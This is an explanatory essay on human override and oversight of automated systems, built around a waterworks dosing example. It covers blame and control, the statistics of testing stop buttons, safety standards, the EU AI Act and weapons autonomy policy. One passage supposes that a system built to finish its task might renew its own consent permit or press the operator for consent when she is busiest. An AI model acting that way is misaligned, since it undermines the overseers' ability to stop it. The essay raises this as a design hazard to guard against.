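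Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, gives an account of when a mask excuses somebody. In one example, Doug, a paramedic, is handcuffed and chained to a streetlight when he sees a person in respiratory failure. He struggles but can't get free in time. He could normally save the person, but the handcuffs mask this ability, and he isn't to blame. If he had put the handcuffs on himself because he wanted the person to die, he would be to blame, even if he then instinctively struggled to get free. Turyn concludes that a mask undermines blame only if it actually interferes with the agent, and only if the agent didn't bring it about voluntarily or allow it through negligence.

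By this standard, the blown fuse doesn't excuse an operator who never pressed the button, because it didn't interfere with anything she did. An operator who pressed the button and found that it didn't work is excused, unless she saw at the start of her shift that the lamp was out and told nobody.

Turyn also argues that a partial mask can reduce blame without removing it. Eric is pushed off balance but can still steer his fall. He could land in a pile of garbage, but he chooses to land on Fabian's foot. He is more to blame than someone who had no control over where she fell, and less than someone who stamped on the foot without being off balance. An operator who is busy with three other lines but could have glanced at line 7 seems to be in Eric's position. If ten lines failed at once and she had no time to look, the overload would excuse her completely, unless she was responsible for it.

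The operator usually won't be responsible. The manager gave her ten lines, which left her no spare time even when all of them were working properly. Engineers added the lockout for the high-pressure pump, and somebody approved the fast line, which no operator could stop in time. These people presumably had time to think and could have chosen differently, so even a strict defender of the principle of alternative possibilities can hold them responsible. The operator's agreeing to do the job is a weak reason to blame her unless she knew how little time a fault would leave her and had some say in the matter.

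Cohen and Handfield object to the idea that the willing addict is responsible for taking the drug because she freely chose to become addicted. They argue that a free choice doesn't obviously make somebody responsible for all its consequences, unless those were reasonably foreseeable. They add that she would seem just as responsible if she had been an addict from birth.

The drunk driver could foresee an accident, and the manager could have foreseen the overload. The case of a designer who put the stop circuit on a supply that a surge could reach is less clear, because it depends on what a competent designer would have known. The engineers who added the lockout may have done nothing wrong. If they weighed the harms fairly and found that nearly every press the lockout blocked would be a mistake, then nobody may be to blame for the overdose on the rare night when it blocks a correct one.

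### Tracking and tracing

The responsibility gap problem is the worry that nobody will be responsible for what an automated system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent such gaps through design. They argue that it isn't enough for a person to be "in the loop", because she may have too little information or too few options, or be unable to respond appropriately in the circumstances. She may also misjudge what the system can do, as the operator does when she trusts a dead button. Naming her as the responsible person wouldn't solve the problem, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming somebody who lacked them would be unfair and might not succeed in court.

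Their account draws on what John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control, which depends on how an action actually comes about. Roughly, the process in the agent that produces the action must be one that would recognise good reasons in many circumstances and act on them in some. Black never intervenes, so he isn't part of the process that leads Jones to act. Jones can therefore have guidance control over his action even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

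Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this idea to machines and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system should be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
- **Tracing:** it should always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

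Neither condition mentions an override. Suppose the fast dosing line shut off its own pump whenever the dose passed a limit the engineers had set to protect public health. The line would respond to the engineers' reasons and to the state of the water, and an investigator could trace a badly chosen limit back to them. It could meet both conditions even though no operator could stop the pump in time.

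An ordinary line can have a stop button and a named operator and still not track her reasons. If the fuse has blown, the line goes on overdosing no matter what reasons she has for stopping it. The log records that she was on duty, so the overdose is easy to trace to her, but a fair investigator would also look for whoever approved the circuit.

Finks and masks also matter for tracking, because tracking depends on how a system *would* respond. Guidance control lets us set Black aside, since he wasn't part of what led Jones to act. If an engineer set the fuse aside for the same reason, she would conclude that the line responds to its operator when in fact it wouldn't. She would be leaving out an essential part of the machine, even though the fuse may be irrelevant to the operator's character.

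### Blame and prevention

When the investigators ask what the operator could have done, they might be trying to decide whether to blame her or to find out whether anybody could have protected the water. The table shows why they need to keep these questions apart.

| | The button works | The fuse has blown, and she doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| She presses when she sees the reading | She isn't to blame, and the line stops | She isn't to blame, but the overdose continues |
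| She lets the line run to avoid a report | She is to blame, and the overdose continues | She is to blame for not trying, and the overdose continues |

Whether the operator is to blame depends on what she does, but the water is safe only if she presses the button and it works. In the right-hand column, a more conscientious operator would change only who deserves the blame.

*Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that a person can be responsible without being in control, and that even someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt about this. If so, finding that someone is responsible doesn't show that anyone was in control. A waterworks could have a trained operator at every desk, each fully responsible for what she does, and still have no way to stop an overdose.

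To prevent harm, the operator needs the local ability to stop the line in the kind of fault that has occurred. It doesn't matter whether the obstacle is internal or external to her, or whether it is permanent or appears only when she tries. Fara and Whittle could agree that the line would keep running if she pressed the override, even though they disagree about whether she is able to stop it. The factory therefore doesn't have to settle the debate about Jones before it repairs the circuit.

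Blame can still do some good indirectly. A manager who expects to be blamed for the staffing level has a reason to hire a second operator, and a designer who expects to be blamed for the fuse has a reason to move it to a protected supply. But the operator can't repair the circuit from her desk, so fear of blame would at most make her press a dead button sooner. If the works dismisses her and leaves the fuse as it is, her replacement won't be able to stop the line either.

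## How can an override be tested and built so that it works when needed?

The waterworks can't repair its stop button until somebody discovers that it fails, and the maintenance log won't help much with that. Operators have pressed the button on 300 Mondays over almost six years, and the valve has closed every time. But the fuse blows only in a surge, and none of those tests took place during one, so the log would look the same whether the button worked in every surge or in none.

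### What 300 passes show

Statisticians can turn a run of passes into an upper limit on how often the button fails. Suppose it fails on a share p of presses and the tests are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long run of passes unlikely, so we set aside every value of p that would give the run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value left is the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence:

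p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

300 Monday tests: 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

On this evidence the button fails on at most about one press in a hundred, provided that the press resembles the Monday tests. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 attempts happened during serious faults, so a random sample of 300 would have included about six of those, but the Monday tests include none. Another fifty years of Monday tests would lower the bound to about 0.1 per cent but still wouldn't show whether the button works during a surge.

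Suppose the works now stages four drills with realistic faults, and the button works in all of them:

Four drills: 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53, or about 53 per cent

So four successful drills can't rule out a button that fails in half of all serious faults, since such a button would pass all four about 6 per cent of the time. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to 10 per cent would take 29 successful drills, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299. The 53 per cent bound also assumes that the four drills are a random sample of the faults the works will face. If each drill reproduced a different kind of fault, the works has tested each kind only once, and the bound for each is 95 per cent.

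The four drills are still more useful than the 300 Monday tests, because a design that can't work in a surge will fail the first drill that includes one. Four drills have a 94 per cent chance of exposing a button that fails in half of serious faults. They have only a 34 per cent chance of exposing one that fails in a tenth of them, so passing all four is weak evidence that a button is reliable.

### What a drill has to reproduce

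A drill finds a failure only if it includes whatever causes that failure. The table applies this to the waterworks.

| What could defeat the override | A test that would miss it | A drill that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The press trips a breaker | Pressing on a quiet day | Pressing while every alarm and pump is drawing power |
| The controller reopens the valve | Testing the stop circuit by itself | Pressing while the controller repeats its command, then watching the valve |
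| The surge blows the fuse | Pressing before the surge | Applying the surge first and then pressing |
| The lockout refuses the command | Pressing while the pump is slow | Pressing while the pump is above its speed limit |
| The harm comes too soon | Timing the pump from the press | Timing it from the start of the fault |
| The operator is overloaded | Telling her which line to stop | Disturbing several lines on an ordinary shift without warning her |

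The works could run these drills safely by sending the water to waste, though it would lose production and might blow some fuses. A simulator is cheaper, but it would test the operator and not the breaker, because false readings on a screen put no load on the electrical supply.

Nobody can test an override against every possible fault. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, admits that interventions are hard to study in a laboratory because the problems that prompt them are exceptional, and people can't anticipate or systematically reproduce them.

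The works therefore needs other kinds of evidence. An engineer who reads the wiring diagram can see, without pressing anything, that the stop circuit and the controller share a supply. John McDermid, a safety engineer, asks in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) for "justified confidence" in the people as well as the machine. An operator can override only if she has the time, knowledge and skill. McDermid adds that her knowledge should come from a source independent of the system. If she has only the controller's display, she may end up approving whatever the controller proposes.

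### Failure on demand

Engineers who design protective equipment already have terms for much of this. Their field, functional safety, deals with protection that depends on equipment working correctly. Its basic standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition defines the *probability of dangerous failure on demand* as a safety system's unavailability to perform its function when a demand occurs. For the stop button, an overdose is a demand.

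The definition fits the waterworks well, but a common way of calculating the figure doesn't. Suppose a hidden defect disables the button about once in ten years, or 520 weeks. It arises at some random point between two Monday tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half a week:

0.5 ÷ 520 ≈ 0.001

The button is dead about a thousandth of the time, so an engineer might estimate that it will fail on one demand in a thousand. That is a respectable figure, near the boundary between the second and third of the four safety integrity levels that IEC 61508 sets for functions people need no more than once a year.

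The estimate is sound if emergencies occur independently of the button's condition, but with the vulnerable fuse they don't. The fuse rarely disables the button, but it always does so when a surge has caused an overdose, so the probability of failure on those demands is 1.

IEC 61508 also defines a *common-cause failure*, in which one or more events make two or more separate channels fail together, so that the whole system fails. Suppose the works installs a second button, and each button fails on one demand in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 10,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of each button's failures have a cause that disables the other too:

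Independent failures: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

A tenth shared: 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

The pair of buttons now fails on about one demand in 900. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared causes, so making either button more reliable in other respects would hardly help. In the surge case, the stop circuit also shares a cause of failure with the controller that creates the danger.

### What the rules ask for

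A rule about overrides might require a device, such as a button. Or it might require that people can stop the machine, either in most circumstances, which Whittle calls a global ability, or in the conditions that call for it. Many rules mix these requirements.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the emergency stop to be "available and operational at all times" and to override other functions in every operating mode. After a stop, no start command may take effect until somebody resets the emergency stop by hand. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodic review since October 2025.

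These clauses require a stop to work "at all times", including during a surge, so the engineers could not let the controller reopen the valve. The lockout on the high-pressure pump also looks unacceptable if the button counts as an emergency stop, so they would have to protect the pipe in some other way. UN Regulation No. 157, by contrast, lets a car suppress its driver's input in some cases. ISO 13850 covers only the machine's part in an override, so a plant could comply with it and still give one operator ten lines to watch.

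The standard also excludes machines for which, in ISO's words, "an emergency stop would not reduce the risk". The fast dosing line might be one of them if a single glass of its water were poisonous, because the pump stops only after the water has left. The exclusion seems reasonable, since a useless button would give false comfort, but the works must then find other protection for the line that the operator controls least.

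Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The assigned overseers must be able to override the system's output "in any particular situation" and to halt the system in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

It seems more natural to read Article 14 as requiring an override to work when it matters than as a list of equipment, which a supplier could satisfy by delivering a button and a manual. The words "effectively" and "in any particular situation" support this reading. So does the article's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks, since a button that failed in every serious fault would do little to reduce them. However, the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for argument.

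Regulators won't have to settle this soon. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including safety components in the water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

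US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also give feedback on their status, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023.

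This isn't a general requirement for an override, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch. The directive comes closer to requiring one when it defines operator-supervised weapons, a subclass designed so that operators can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. That is a local ability with a deadline. The directive also calls for testing in realistic operational conditions, which can produce evidence that we can't get from the 300 Mondays.

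The directive's text may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early October. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law. The bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't specify what that judgement involves.

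### A stop that shares nothing with the fault

The works needs a stop channel that doesn't depend on the breaker, the fuse or the controller. The existing valve needs five seconds of power to close. Engineers could add a second valve that electricity holds open and a spring pushes shut, with a button that cuts the power. A surge that blew the fuse would then close the second valve by itself. The controller couldn't reopen that valve if it had no connection to it.

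A second channel can easily look independent but fail along with the first. A spare button on the same power supply would fail in the same surge. Two channels on separate supplies might run the same faulty software, or the same technician might have miswired both. The operator also needs an independent reading of the dose. At Knight Capital, staff relied on a monitoring tool that lagged when trading was heavy, so even with a separate way to disconnect the system, they would not have known any sooner that they should use it.

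The valve costs money, and it would also cause needless stops, because any brief loss of power would now close it. If the chemical is a disinfectant, each stop could send untreated water to people's homes. The works could keep a reserve of treated water to cover short interruptions, but a long one might be as dangerous as an overdose.

An independent channel does nothing for an operator who is too slow or too busy to use it.

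### Buying time

On the fast line, the operator needs 20 seconds and has 15. A holding tank that kept the water for ten seconds longer would give her 25.

The works could also limit how quickly the controller may change the dose. Suppose the water becomes harmful at three times the normal dose, and the controller may raise the dose by only 5 per cent of normal each second:

(3 − 1) ÷ 0.05 = 40 seconds

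A slow fault gives the operator more time to respond, but it is also harder to notice. If the reading doesn't look wrong until the dose reaches 1.5 times normal, ten seconds have already passed. She then needs her usual 20, which leaves ten of the 40 seconds to spare.

A system can also act in stages. Knight could have let its new software trade under a small limit for the first hour, so that a mistake would have cost less while staff worked out what was wrong.

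Slowing a machine down makes it less useful. The dosing line would take 20 seconds to double the dose if the river suddenly became dirtier, and a trading firm that waited an hour would lose business.

The University of York piece suggests an automated off switch for cases where no person could react fast enough. McDermid's example is a stock market whose computers suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. On the fast dosing line, a sensor could cut the pump as soon as the dose passed a limit. This would probably keep the water safer than any button could, but the sensor would be overriding the line instead of the operator. The switch would work only if the sensor recognised the fault, so engineers would have to test it under realistic faults too.

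### Keeping people in reserve

Faster equipment doesn't help an operator who has too many lines to look after. By the fan-out formula, a shared fault can cut the number she can handle from ten to two, so a works that staffs for quiet days will have too few operators during such a fault. It could hire enough for the bad night, but most of them would have little to do on most nights and would stop paying attention. They might spend the quiet hours on maintenance or training near the control room, provided they can leave that work at once. A colleague on call who needs half an hour to arrive will be too late if the water leaves in two minutes.

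A single button that stopped all ten lines would be cheaper. The operator would make one decision instead of ten, and she would no longer be limited to saving two lines. But she would also stop any healthy lines, which might make her hesitate, and the button would need a supply that the shared fault couldn't affect.

### Halting unless somebody consents

The remedies so far leave the machine running until a person acts. Designers can reverse this default, so that the machine stops unless a person keeps consenting. Some trains, for example, stop unless the driver keeps operating a handle or pedal.

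Suppose each dosing line runs on a five-minute permit, which the operator renews after looking at the reading. On the night of the shared fault, she didn't look at line 7 for ten minutes. With permits, the line would have halted within five, even though she hadn't noticed the overdose. This is the only remedy here that stops a line because the operator isn't paying attention. It would also stop the line if she fainted or, provided the permit signal has to reach the valve, if a wire were cut.

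But a permit has to be shorter than the time until the harm. On the fast line the water leaves after 15 seconds and the pump takes 4 to stop, so a permit could last at most 11 seconds. The operator would have to consent about 2,600 times in an eight-hour shift, and withhold consent whenever the reading looked odd. The slower lines are demanding too:

10 lines × 12 permits an hour = 120 consents an hour, or one every 30 seconds

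If she missed one renewal in a thousand, the works would have about three needless halts a day. She would soon be renewing permits by habit, like the users of AI agents who approve requests just to clear them. The log would then show that she had consented to the overdose. Longer permits would keep her more attentive but let more bad water through.

The signal also has to come from her. If the software could renew its own permit, or a fault left the signal stuck on, the line would keep running. A system built to finish its task might also prompt her repeatedly for consent, or prompt her when she was busiest.

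Reversing the default makes sense only if halting is safer than carrying on. A car that stopped dead in the fast lane of a motorway would endanger its passengers. Such a system should instead reach what McDermid calls a *minimum risk state*. For a car, this may be the side of the road, which takes a few tens of seconds to reach. A ship might have to operate for several days to get to port, or else stay where it is and wait for rescue. Of the forms of control he discusses, reaching a minimum risk state is the hardest to assure, because the system has to keep working safely while part of it is broken.

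At the waterworks, a lapsed permit might therefore switch the line to a small, fixed dose from a separate pump. No one would get untreated water, and the faulty controller would no longer set the dose. The works would have to maintain and test that pump too, including under a surge.

### Interventions short of a full stop

The operator who let line 7 run to avoid a report had a poor reason, but even conscientious people may avoid a stop button when stopping and restarting are expensive. Herrmann proposes giving them an option between a complete shutdown and letting the process run. A system has what he calls *intervenability* if its interface supports many kinds of temporary change. The system stays active in the background during the change and resumes by itself after a set time or event.

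His example is the automatic brake in lorries. Some drivers switch it off where cars join a motorway, because a car cutting in can trigger unwanted braking, and they sometimes forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the brake for a preset time, then switch it back on and signal that it had done so.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the planning they need. At the first, the user only pauses the system or rejects a decision. At the second, she takes over the detailed control or corrects the result, and at the third, she temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules. At the fourth, she experiments by making a change and watching what it does. At the fifth, she makes changes that take effect later, and at the sixth, she changes several processes that affect one another. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test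 them in experiments of his own.

In an emergency, such as a fault shared by ten lines, an operator has a sixth-level problem but may only have enough attention for a first-level intervention. Her interface should therefore make the simplest intervention the easiest to reach. Herrmann also asks for controls as quick to use as an emergency stop, a clear display of who is in control, a way to undo an intervention, and a record of each one. The record helps with repairs, because if operators keep making the same correction, the factory should change the controller.

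He adds that employees need to know their organisation will back them. Many will reject an AI system's result only if established practice protects or encourages such decisions. At the waterworks, managers might stop requiring a report when a stop turns out to be needless, and thank the person who made it. This would take little effort and would address a failure that changes to the wiring can't fix.

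For serious faults, though, automatic resumption is a weakness. If the operator paused line 7 for five minutes and then became absorbed in line 2, the overdose would restart when the pause ended. Herrmann's design can also be configured so that the system ends an intervention that might lead to danger. A controller that misjudged the danger could then cancel a correct intervention, which would mask the operator's ability to override. The works should probably use temporary interventions for routine corrections and keep a separate stop that only a person can reset. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, so there is little evidence about how people would use one.

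### Control without an override

Some of these remedies set limits on what the machine can do before anyone needs to intervene. Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes about military technology, argues that such limits can give people meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or recall after launch. He objects to definitions of control that require a person to oversee every attack. He calls these definitions bans in disguise because they would rule out some anti-missile defences that have been in use for decades.

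Wood holds that people control a weapon by setting the rules it follows, which Sean Welsh named the *policy loop*, and don't need to be in the *firing loop*, where the weapon carries out those rules. Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. Others concern time and place. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a tractor. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or send it only at night when farmers are indoors. They could also require several sensors to agree before it fires, and program it never to attack anything that bears certain markings.

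Wood compares this to setting a thermostat. The person who chose 72 degrees controls the temperature even though the thermostat does the adjusting, and she would still control it if she could change the setting only in the early morning. Wood uses the example against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, since a thermostat can't respond to a moral reason such as a visitor's illness. If the visitor suffers from the cold, Wood blames the person who forgot to change the setting and sees no loss of control.

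Wood also doubts that having a person approve each strike guarantees control. Some military software recommends targets, and an analyst who defers to it is not using her own judgement, even though she makes the final choice. A planner who thinks carefully about where to send an autonomous weapon may have more control than this analyst. The operator who renews 2,600 permits in a shift is a good example of this problem.

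Wood's claim holds only if the users act in good faith and understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. He grants that mistakes will happen, but says that if the anti-tank weapon hits a bulldozer, its users still controlled it, as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling each fragment. He thinks control concerns the actions and processes that people set in motion, because nobody fully controls outcomes.

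One reply is that limits depend on assumptions that can fail after launch. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute that predates Wood's paper, lists three forms of control: people can limit the weapon, limit where they use it, or interact with it during use. The third lets an operator step in if the other two falter, or if events "invalidate planning assumptions", a phrase Puscas takes from a 2020 report. Suppose the weapon is restricted to night-time, but rain is due in the morning, so the farmers bring in the harvest overnight. The restriction was sensible, but the tractors are now in the field and nobody can call the weapon back.

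Wood could answer that this is bad luck of a kind soldiers already accept with artillery and mines. That seems fair as a claim about who is responsible, but it is less convincing as a claim about protection, because an override might have saved the farmers. The answer also depends on the kind of limit. A five-mile range protects a distant city whatever goes wrong nearer the launch site, whereas a restriction to night-time works only if somebody has correctly predicted where people will be.

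The dosing line could have a limit of the second kind. Engineers could fit a narrow pipe that lets through at most twice the normal flow of chemical, which would be harmless in the amount of water the works usually treats. The pipe needs no power or operator, and it would still limit the flow during a surge, a software fault or an unforeseen fault. It would also act instantly on the fast line. The drawback is that the works couldn't exceed twice the normal flow in the rare weeks when the river water needed more.

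But the pipe limits the flow of chemical, and the danger depends on how much water dilutes it. In a drought the works might treat half as much water, and the same flow would then give four times the normal dose. If the engineers who chose the pipe had not thought of droughts, the operator would still need her button.
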